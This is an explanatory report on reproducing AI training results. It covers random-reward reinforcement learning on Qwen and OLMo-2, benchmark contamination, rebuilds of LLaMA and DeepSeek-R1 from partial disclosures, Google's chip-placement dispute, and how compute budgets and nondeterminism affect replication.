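If Alibaba released the training corpus, researchers could check whether each of the 500 problems appears in it, how often, and whether it comes with a solution. They could then compare the gains on problems that were in the corpus with the gains on those that were not. This would be a better control than RandomCalculation because both groups would contain competition problems of roughly the same kind.

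A search could miss translated or reworded problems, and finding a problem in the corpus would not prove that the model remembered it. Tests like Wu and colleagues' would still be useful for checking whether it did. A developer that wanted to keep its corpus private could run the search itself and publish the overlap with common benchmarks, a disclosure that transparency indexes cover.

Without the training corpus, researchers have to argue from descriptions of it. Chen and colleagues wanted to show that their training problems, which came from DeepScaleR, were new to Qwen. DeepScaleR draws on AMC, AIME and two other sources. Alibaba's technical report lists none of the four among the datasets for Qwen2.5-Math, so Chen and colleagues concluded that there was no overlap.

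But the list includes NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems that Wu and colleagues cite as their source for AMC and AIME questions. Their memory test also suggests that Qwen had been trained on many AMC problems and some from AIME 2024. The conclusion that there was no overlap is therefore doubtful, and nobody can check it directly without the corpus.

Chen and colleagues have other evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. They trained a Llama model that its developer had fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen. But they also say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500,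 so this is weak evidence that contamination is irrelevant. Their smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, may also be contaminated but did not achieve similar gains, which is better evidence that contamination is not enough by itself to produce them.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already accurate. Suppose a model writes *G* responses to a problem and *c* of them are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct responses a combined advantage of *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G* over the group average, and random rewards lose all of this on average. With 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The loss also varies less between groups when most responses are correct, which fits the smoother training curves of stronger models.

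This formula explains why a strong model loses less, but not why it should improve. It also gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 responses are correct. Chen and colleagues therefore also show that when most responses are correct, less of the loss comes from cases in which wrongly rewarded responses outnumber unrewarded correct ones. They argue that this makes strong models more likely to improve.

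### Testing the explanations on OLMo-2

Mao and colleagues tested these ideas on OLMo-2-1124-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute published the model's training data and checkpoints from throughout its training. The first stage trained the model on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. The second, called mid-training, used a smaller selection of higher-quality and more task-focused text. All the checkpoints have the same architecture and number of weights.

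Mao and colleagues chose one checkpoint from the end of the first stage and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint write responses to arithmetic word problems, saved them, and gave each response a random reward. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, so within a set the two checkpoints learned from identical text and rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

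| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before training | Best final score | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | End of first stage | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of first stage | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Early mid-training | End of first stage | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

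The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from each set of responses. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this difference, because the same wrong responses had been rewarded by chance for both checkpoints. It might still explain why one set worked better than the other.

The best scores are less informative than the averages. Researchers need the correct answers to know which of 16 runs did best, so selecting the best run brings back some of the information that random rewards were meant to remove. A checkpoint that reached 80% in its best run gained only 4.5 points on average.

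Mao and colleagues also trained many other checkpoints, this time letting each learn from its own responses. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with average gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points. By the end of the first stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

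That last result was not stable. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how far a model can get from its present state with further training. A model's current score can be a poor predictor of this. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Reachability describes this difference between checkpoints but does not explain what produced it.

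### Whether contamination can explain the OLMo-2 results

Mao and colleagues object that contamination cannot fully explain why random rewards work, since OLMo-2 improved on program-generated problems whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised. They acknowledge that a large corpus could still contain a problem matching one generated from a template. OLMo-2's training data is public, so someone could at least search it for matches.

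The objection is persuasive if contamination means training on the test questions, but less so if the question is whether the gains depend on particular training data. OLMo-2's mid-training data included arithmetic word problems like those in the experiment, including GSM8K's training questions, so the large gains from random rewards first appeared once the model had begun training on such problems. The rest of the data mixture and the learning rate changed at the same stage, so the checkpoints alone cannot show which change mattered.

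Mao and colleagues argue that a model is generalising when it applies a familiar procedure to a new problem, even if it has read many similar problems. This seems right, and it may help reconcile their results with Wu and colleagues'. Both teams used generated problems, but only one found large gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues' word problems resembled material in OLMo-2's training data. Wu and colleagues' long expressions may have been less familiar to Qwen, but nobody outside Alibaba can check its training data.

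Another experiment suggests that random rewards can do more than help a model recall answers to particular questions. Mao and colleagues took a later mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and replaced its training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics problems, so the model had no answers to recall. This training may have strengthened a general way of responding to requests for mathematics. Mao and colleagues say this could be an early form of self-improvement, or just a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already find.

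Mao and colleagues' results also partly conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards did not help OLMo-2. The two teams used different problems and different versions of the model, and Mao and colleagues' results varied greatly between checkpoints and runs. The cause of the original gains in Qwen is still unsettled. Memorised answers, code habits, clipping and a low starting score could all have contributed.

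The main comparison in Mao and colleagues' study needed the checkpoints but not the open data. Without the checkpoints, the researchers would have had to compare models such as Qwen and Llama, which differ in much more than how long they have trained. Outsiders could run the same experiment on a company's published checkpoints even if the company kept its data private.

Mao and colleagues could identify the arithmetic problems as a possible cause because they knew what was in the data. A detailed enough description of the mid-training mix would also have allowed this. The obvious next experiment is to repeat mid-training without the arithmetic problems and see whether random rewards still work, which would require the text itself. Mao and colleagues cite Zhao and others, who varied the pretraining data and found that later training amplified patterns the models had learned from it.

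### Adding invented facts to OLMo's training

Some experiments cannot be run without the original training text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns and then forgets facts. They wrote passages about people, places and events that do not exist, so the model could not already know them. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining from saved checkpoints, using its original data, and inserted the passages into some of the batches.

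At intervals they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about the invented facts. Some sentences repeated the wording of the passages, some reworded it, and others required combining several facts. The probability jumped just after the model read a passage, then declined as it went back to ordinary text, quickly at first and more slowly later, roughly following a power law. When the model read the same passage again, the probability rose again, and over several readings the gains could accumulate faster than the model lost them.

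The model forgot facts faster when they were repeated word for word than when they were paraphrased, which gives one reason why removing duplicates from training data may help. Training with larger batches slowed forgetting. Checkpoints that had already trained on more text were not noticeably better at learning new facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that models learn little about rare subjects because they forget each mention before the next one appears.

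Researchers could insert invented facts while fine-tuning an open-weight model, but they would have to choose the surrounding text. How fast a model forgets may depend on what it is trained on next, and switching to unfamiliar text could itself disturb what it has learned. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing with the text OLMo would have been trained on anyway. They also restored the saved state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that calculates changes to the weights, so that training resumed as if it had never stopped.

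## Attempts to rebuild systems from partial disclosures

When a developer withholds part of a system, outsiders sometimes try to rebuild it from what is public and guess at the rest. Meta, for example, described the training data of its first LLaMA models without releasing it. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper about the method, but not the full recipe. Google released the code of a chip-design program, but not the chip designs used to train it.

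### Meta's LLaMA and the missing dataset

The first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, are long obsolete but still a useful case, because the gap between what Meta disclosed and what a rebuild needed was narrow. *LLaMA* (2023), by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, gave the architecture, the main training settings and a list of seven data sources with their shares. Common Crawl supplied 67% of the data and C4, an already cleaned collection of web pages, another 15%. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them but did not release the data or the code used to filter it.

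In April 2023 the company Together and several academic partners published RedPajama, an attempt to rebuild the dataset from Meta's description. They had to make several choices that the description left open:

| What Meta's paper said | What RedPajama's makers chose |
|---|---|
| Five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, not named | One snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
| A classifier kept pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites; no cut-off given | Their own classifier, with a cut-off that brought the amount of text close to Meta's |
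| Rules removed poor code files by line length and share of letters and digits; no numbers given | No line over 1,000 characters, an average line of at most 100, and at least 25% letters and digits |
| Books with more than 90% overlap removed; no method given | SimHash, a standard way to find near-copies |

Together reported 1.2 trillion tokens in RedPajama, compared with an estimated 1.25 trillion for LLaMA. RedPajama had 878 billion tokens from Common Crawl, close to LLaMA's 852 billion, but only 59 billion tokens of code, compared with LLaMA's 100 billion. The close match for web pages is weak evidence that the two sets contain the same pages, because the team chose the cut-off to make the totals agree. Three of RedPajama's five Common Crawl snapshots were also newer than any Meta had used.

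Two groups then trained models on RedPajama. Together's model with 7 billion weights scored about four points below the LLaMA model of the same size on HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. Together thought this was partly because its supercomputer's older chips had forced it to use a less suitable 16-bit number format. Geng and Liu at Berkeley trained OpenLLaMA on the same data, copying LLaMA's published architecture and settings. On a different set of tests, their models with 7 and 13 billion weights averaged 0.55 and 0.57, the same as the LLaMA models of those sizes. They had left out two tests on which their model did so well that they suspected the training data included test material.

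OpenLLaMA succeeded by the standard of equivalent retraining, since Meta's description and some sensible guesses were enough to produce a model of about the same quality. But the equal average scores do not show that Meta's filters were unimportant. RedPajama's filters may have worked equally well, or worse in ways the tests were too coarse to detect. Finding out would have required training the same model on both datasets.

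Meta did not release the dataset in response. Its July 2023 paper on Llama 2 gave less detail than the first Llama paper, describing the data as a new mix from publicly available sources without listing them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing 17 points

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code for running them and a paper explaining the method. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that this raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which also learned from worked examples, reached 79.8%.

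DeepSeek has published parts of its training infrastructure, but it withheld the training data and, at first, many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to fill these gaps. Some groups tried to repeat the reinforcement learning, and others tried to rebuild the smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses.

The best-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning is *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It tried to reproduce a side experiment rather than R1 itself, whose base model has 671 billion weights. In that experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model, by reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47% on AIME 2024. The ByteDance team reached only 30% with plain GRPO. Other groups had already had similar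 trouble, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details.

They closed the gap by adding techniques one after another:

| Version of the training method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses that were cut off for length | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise very long responses gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
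| Skip questions that are too easy or too hard | 50% |
| DeepSeek's experiment, for comparison | 47% |

The second and fourth rows belong to a single technique for handling long responses, so there are four techniques in all.

### How the four techniques work

The first technique, which the team calls overlong reward shaping, deals with responses that run past the maximum length. Software normally cuts off such a response and marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound, which penalizes the model for good reasoning. The team first excluded these responses from training. Then it added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 0.5.

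The second, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%. The 20% limit hardly restrains tokens that are already probable, but it keeps a token with a probability of 1% from rising above about 1.2% in one round. Common tokens therefore displace rare ones until the model writes nearly the same response every time and has nothing new to learn from. With the 28% limit, a token could grow from 1% to 10% in 10 rounds instead of 13. The team left the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let training push the probability of rare tokens down to zero.

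The third concerns how much each token counts. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. If one response has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each gets half the weight, so a token in the long one counts a ninth as much as a token in the short one. Plain GRPO therefore barely penalizes long responses full of repetition or gibberish. The team pooled all the tokens instead, which gives the long response 90% of the weight. This added only one point to the score, but the team found it made training more stable.

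The last technique, dynamic sampling, discards questions the model can't learn from and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full. GRPO scores each response against its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 responses are correct or all 16 are wrong. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly all 16 times, which would otherwise shrink the useful part of each batch.

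Dynamic sampling added 8 points, the largest gain in the table, but that may be partly because it came last. Yu and colleagues added the techniques in a single order and give one score for each version, without reporting how much scores would vary across repeated training runs. They also warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences during reinforcement learning. The total rise from 30% to 50% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the gains of one, two or three points could easily be noise.

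### A match by a different route

DAPO scored 50% on AIME and DeepSeek scored 47%, but the difference is less than one problem, and the two teams tested their models differently. It is safer to say that DAPO matched DeepSeek's result. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B, so any AIME problems that model had already seen would have helped both.

Whether DAPO recovered DeepSeek's method is a separate matter. A revised version of DeepSeek's own preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists the settings for the Qwen experiment, which allows a comparison:

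| Setting | DeepSeek's experiment | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Mathematics, code and science | 17,000 mathematics problems |
| Responses per question | 16 | 16 |
| Responses per weight update | 512 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | Yes | No |
| Longest response, in tokens | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| Clipping limits | Not listed | 20% down, 28% up |
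| Temperature when tested on AIME | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The clipping limit is the most interesting of the missing details. For the first stage of R1's own reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues give a clip ratio of 10, where the usual value is 0.2. In the standard formula, this lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value before clipping begins, and removes the lower limit. They warn that a low ratio can discard the training signal from many tokens and weaken the model. *DeepSeek-R1* also credits one team member with proposing a large clipping range and showing that it mattered.

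DeepSeek and ByteDance both found that ordinary clipping was too tight. ByteDance raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, while DeepSeek almost eliminated clipping for R1. If DeepSeek did the same in the Qwen experiment, the plain version that scored 30% was not a fair test of DeepSeek's method. An outsider could now repeat the 30% run with a clip ratio of 10 and see how much of the gap disappears. The January 2025 disclosures did not include enough information to plan that experiment.

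Yu and colleagues also report needing half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The steps are comparable because each used 512 responses. The amount of computing is less comparable because DAPO generates extra responses and discards them. The team found that this added little to its own training time, but it could not measure DeepSeek's.

Unlike DeepSeek, the ByteDance team released its training code and data. The team collected problems from websites and competition pages, then used a language model to rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check reliably. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 was changed so that its answer was 11 + 2 + 6, or 19.

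Other developers quickly picked up the techniques. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) tracked seven widely used open-source programs for this kind of training. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method, only 37 had their method added to any of them. Clip-Higher was added to its first program within a day and is now in all seven. Dynamic sampling is in six, and the other two techniques are in five each. Researchers can switch a technique on or off in these programs by changing a setting, which makes it easy to test, though adoption does not prove that it works.

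### Rebuilding the smaller models

The six smaller models were easier to rebuild. DeepSeek had made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1. It released the resulting weights but not the examples. Because R1's weights were public, outsiders could use R1 to generate new examples.

Zhang and colleagues describe eight substitute datasets, which range from 817 examples to 1.4 million. Their makers typically collected problems from public sources, had R1 solve them, and kept the solutions whose answers they could verify. The scores on AIME 2024 for models with 32 billion weights were close to DeepSeek's when the dataset was large:

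| Dataset | Examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

These are successful equivalent retrainings, at least for competition mathematics. They also show that very different data can produce the same scores. Light-R1's makers used only mathematics data and started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek started from the base version, and its examples included code, science, writing and general conversation. The two models' scores would probably differ much more on other tasks.

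According to Zhang and colleagues, only Light-R1 and LIMO reported properly removing test questions from their substitute datasets, and Light-R1 found MATH-500 questions in several of the other datasets. That contamination could inflate scores on MATH-500.

Distillation uses R1 to train smaller models that copy its behaviour. It shows that these models are easy to rebuild for anyone who already has R1, but it doesn't check how DeepSeek produced R1. The open weights made it possible to reproduce the smaller models without attempting the harder task of reproducing R1's own training.

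### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek gave much more detail when it submitted the R1 paper to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. The additions included training settings, failed experiments, the types of data and the cost. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and that R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost of the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million.

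DeepSeek's failed experiments are useful to anyone who has tried and failed to reproduce its result. Its first attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion weights or more. An outsider who tried the method on a small model in early 2025 might have concluded that it did not work, without knowing that DeepSeek had had the same experience. Size was not the only factor, because DeepSeek later trained a different model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2-Math-7B, and raised it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version.

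DeepSeek did not release all of its training data to the public. The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the sentence "We also release SFT and RL data to the public at xxx", with the placeholder still in it. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on worked examples.) According to the next sentence, DeepSeek had attached the data for the reviewers. In the published article, Guo and colleagues offer only "data samples", along with statistics and a description of how they generated the rest. Scientific American also reported that DeepSeek had not published its training data with the paper.

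The referees could therefore inspect material that readers cannot. Readers know the categories and quantities of the training data, which is roughly what RedPajama's makers knew about LLaMA's. For example, they know that the reinforcement learning used 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 science questions, and that the worked examples included 395,285 on mathematics, but they do not know which questions and examples were used.

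The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as press reports had suspected since January 2025. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

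This argument is reasonable but limited. The replications mean that R1's performance can be explained without copying, but they cannot rule out that DeepSeek copied anyway. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B has the same limit. DeepSeek chose that model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it could not have been trained on the OpenAI model's reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning works on a model with no such exposure, but it does not show what was in R1's own training data.

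### Google's chip-placement program

In the third case the developer published code, and the dispute became much more bitter. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that a program trained by reinforcement learning could lay out parts of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. The program places large components such as memory blocks one at a time on a grid, and a separate method then arranges the small components around them. The reward is an estimate of layout quality based on wire length and crowding.

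Google expected the program to improve with experience. It pretrained the program on up to 20 blocks from its own AI chips, then trained it further on each new block. In 2022 Google released the code as Circuit Training. It did not release the chip blocks, which are commercial secrets, or, at that time, the pretrained weights. It released the part of the program that calculated the reward only as a compiled file.

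Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what the compiled part did and wrote an open version. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they tested Google's program on public chip designs, training it from scratch on each one. They compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. Simulated annealing often beat Google's program on the program's own measure of quality, and the commercial software generally produced better chips. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial design tool and its layouts got worse without them.

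In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov argued that the *Nature* paper had withheld essential steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. *Nature* had already reviewed the paper by then. In September 2023 it attached a warning that the paper's performance claims were in question, and it removed the warning a year later when it published an addendum by the Google team. At the same time, Google named the method AlphaChip and released weights pretrained on 20 of its chip blocks.

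Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that the San Diego team had skipped pretraining, so the program started with no experience. They added that the team had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs as the original work, had stopped training too early, and had tested on older chip technologies. They also pointed out that Google had used the method in several generations of its own chips.

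The objection about computing power is fair. Reinforcement learning often improves with more experience, so a program tested before it has finished learning will look worse than it is. In principle, the critics could have met this objection by paying for more computing power.

The objection about pretraining is harder to assess. Google's code allowed users to pretrain on their own designs, so the critics did leave out a step that the paper had described as important. But they did not have Google's blocks, and in its own instructions for a public processor design, Google trained the program from scratch because it could not share the pretrained model at the time. The critics' experiment was incomplete if any reasonable set of designs would do for pretraining, but if the benefit depends on Google's blocks, outsiders could not have reproduced the published result from the code.

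Google's release of the pretrained weights was therefore more useful than further argument. Outsiders can start from Google's pretraining and spend their computing budget on the designs they want to test, but they still cannot check how the choice of blocks affected the result. Google's use of the method in its own chips is evidence that its engineers find it useful, but outsiders cannot compare those chips with what another method would have produced.

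### What a failed or successful reproduction shows

A team that follows an incomplete recipe can fail for at least three reasons: the original claim is wrong, the missing part mattered, or the team made a mistake. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a method works. If it does not work, a team might fail to reproduce it, say, 95% of the time. If it does work, a team with the complete recipe might fail 10% of the time, and a team with gaps to fill might fail 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one failure should lower the reader's confidence to about 30% if the team had the complete recipe, but only to about 72% if the recipe was incomplete.

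These numbers are made up, but the difference between the two cases holds generally. Withholding part of a recipe makes failed reproductions less damaging to the developer, whether or not the developer intends this. Ten failed attempts may provide little more evidence than one if every team lacks the same setting, because they may all have failed for the same reason.

A failed rebuild still provides evidence about the disclosure. ByteDance's 30% was strong evidence that a capable team could not get DeepSeek's result from the published description with the standard method. The San Diego experiments showed what a user could expect from Google's public code without pretraining and with moderate computing resources. That helps an engineer decide whether to adopt the code, even if Google is right that its own version performs better.

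A successful reproduction shows that the result can be achieved, and sometimes that it can be achieved more cheaply or with public data. It supports the developer's explanation of the result only if the outsiders used the same method. DAPO reached DeepSeek's score with different data, different clipping and no penalty for drift, so it does not show which of DeepSeek's choices produced the 47%. To find out, someone would need DeepSeek's data to run its actual recipe and change one part at a time.

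## Compute budgets and private optimisations

A team that had all of DeepSeek's data and code would still need enough chips to train the model. The cost of a training run depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and how efficiently the software uses the hardware. A developer that keeps its training software private therefore makes the run more expensive for everyone else to reproduce, and may also be withholding part of the training method.

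### Estimating the cost of a run

Researchers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with the formula *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the number of additions and multiplications. To process one token, the software uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight per token.

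Dividing by the speed of the hardware gives the chip time:

GPU-hours = *C* / (peak speed × utilisation × 3600)

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in operations per second, utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieves, and 3600 converts seconds into hours.

For a model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion training tokens, close to the larger Olmo 3, *C* is 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.15 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts its rental price at $3.25 per hour.

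| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Days on 1,024 GPUs | Cost at $3.25 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 million | 33 | $2.6 million |
| 20% | 1.62 million | 66 | $5.3 million |

At Olmo 3's published throughput of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the 5.5 trillion tokens of its main training stage would take about 0.78 million GPU-hours. The formula gives 0.72 million at the reported utilisation of 41%, which is close enough for planning a budget.

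The formula covers one successful pretraining run and leaves out data preparation, trial runs, failures and post-training. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so *N* should count only the weights that a token uses. NVIDIA's *Stage 0* documents the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights but uses 55 billion per token. Counting all of them would overstate the arithmetic tenfold.

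Private engineering can account for the difference between 20% and 40% utilisation. If a laboratory discloses everything except the software that doubled its utilisation, others can repeat the run at twice the price. A large company could pay that, but a university with a fixed allocation of chip time might have to give up the run.

Outsiders sometimes can't estimate what a model cost to train. Luo and colleagues compared the training costs of small models and left out any whose developers had disclosed neither the chip time nor a usable token count. When they had only a token count, they assumed 70% utilisation, so the real costs were probably higher than their estimates. Transparency indexes score developers on disclosures of this kind.

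### Optimisations that change the cost and those that change the model

Some optimisations do the intended calculation faster. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and a good kernel spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a kernel that sends data between GPUs while it computes. On ordinary workloads for running a model, it was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that did the two jobs separately.

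Engineers also choose how to split a large model across GPUs. By default, NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 768 GPUs. It splits matrices between 2 GPUs, divides the layers into 12 consecutive stages and spreads the experts over 32 GPUs. Someone else could split the model differently and still train essentially the same model, but a poor split would leave many GPUs idle while they waited for data.

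Other optimisations, such as low-precision arithmetic, change what the model learns. Luo and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 0.17 to 1.7 billion weights, once with 16-bit numbers and once with mostly 8-bit numbers in the main matrix calculations. At every size, the 8-bit model's loss was between 0.0031 and 0.0039 higher, which means that it predicted text slightly less well. The largest model trained 36% faster with 8-bit numbers, or 34% faster after allowing for the extra training needed to make up the lost quality. The speedup is worth the small loss in quality, but the 8-bit run produces a different model.

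Batch size, the number of tokens the software processes before each update to the weights, also affects both cost and learning. Larger batches can keep more GPUs busy, but the model then gets fewer updates from the same text. Luo and colleagues sped up training by moving from 24 GPUs to 96, but they kept the batch at about 6.3 million tokens and changed only how the GPUs shared it.

Expert routing is the clearest case of an efficiency measure that becomes part of the model. For each token, a router scores every expert and picks those with the highest scores. If it keeps choosing the same few, the GPUs holding them become overloaded and the other experts get little training. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, adds a bias to each expert's score, which the training software lowers for overloaded experts and raises for underused ones.

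Suppose two experts with scores of 0.30 and 0.28 compete for the last place among those that will process a token. The first has been overloaded, so its bias has fallen to −0.03, while the second has a bias of zero. Their totals are 0.27 and 0.28, so the second expert receives the token and learns from it, which it would not have done without the bias. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that the bias affects only which experts the router picks. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes. DeepSeek adopted this method because the usual one, which adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, can make the model worse.

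The critics' claim that reproduction requires the compute optimisations is therefore too general. Without a developer's kernels, a team can still run the same recipe at greater cost. It does need to know the number format, batch size and routing rule, because these are part of the recipe and a larger budget can't replace them.

Some methods that make training more efficient also change its calculations. While training V4, DeepSeek rounded the gradients for the experts to 16 bits before sending them between GPUs. This halved the traffic, as intended, but also changed the numbers used to update the weights.

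### What DeepSeek published about V3

DeepSeek described V3's engineering in detail in a report of December 2024, and in February 2025 it released code for several of the components.

| Part of V3's training | In DeepSeek's report | In the 2025 code releases |
|---|---|---|
| DualPipe, a schedule for computing and communicating at the same time | Described | Yes |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | Described | Yes, as DeepGEMM |
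| Moving tokens between experts on different GPUs | Described | Yes, as DeepEP |
| Bias rule for balancing experts | Given as a formula | No |
| Complete training program | Outlined | No |
| Training data and its order | Outlined | No |

Publishing an optimisation can let other researchers improve it, as happened with DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe. GPUs in a pipeline each hold a few layers and pass their results to the next GPU, so some are idle at the start and end of each batch. DualPipe feeds data in from both ends and overlaps calculation with communication, so moving tokens between experts adds almost no time, but it requires two copies of the model's weights. Wang and Kantarcioglu report that other researchers later found the two-way design unnecessary and showed how to remove it.

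DeepSeek trained V3 to predict several future tokens at once and found that this improved the model. But predicting extra tokens takes extra training time, and Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that DeepSeek's comparison did not address this. Training it to predict one token at a time might have worked as well with the same amount of computing.

Wang and Kantarcioglu report that training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An outside team could spend a similar sum and build on the published parts of the training program, but it would have to write the rest and find its own data. If the resulting model were worse or the run cost twice as much, the team would not know which missing part was responsible.

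### Why repeating a run can give different weights

The order in which a computer adds numbers affects training and can also change a finished model's answers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

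Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Starting with 10<sup>8</sup>, adding 10<sup>−6</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>8</sup> gives zero, but subtracting 10<sup>8</sup> before adding 10<sup>−6</sup> gives 10<sup>−6</sup>.

Training runs with the same code and data can compute slightly different gradients, especially for attention. Hundreds of processors inside a GPU each compute part of a gradient, and fast software adds each part to the total as soon as it is ready. The order varies between runs, so rounding can make the totals differ in their last digits. The next update then produces slightly different weights, and over hundreds of thousands of updates the runs can drift apart.

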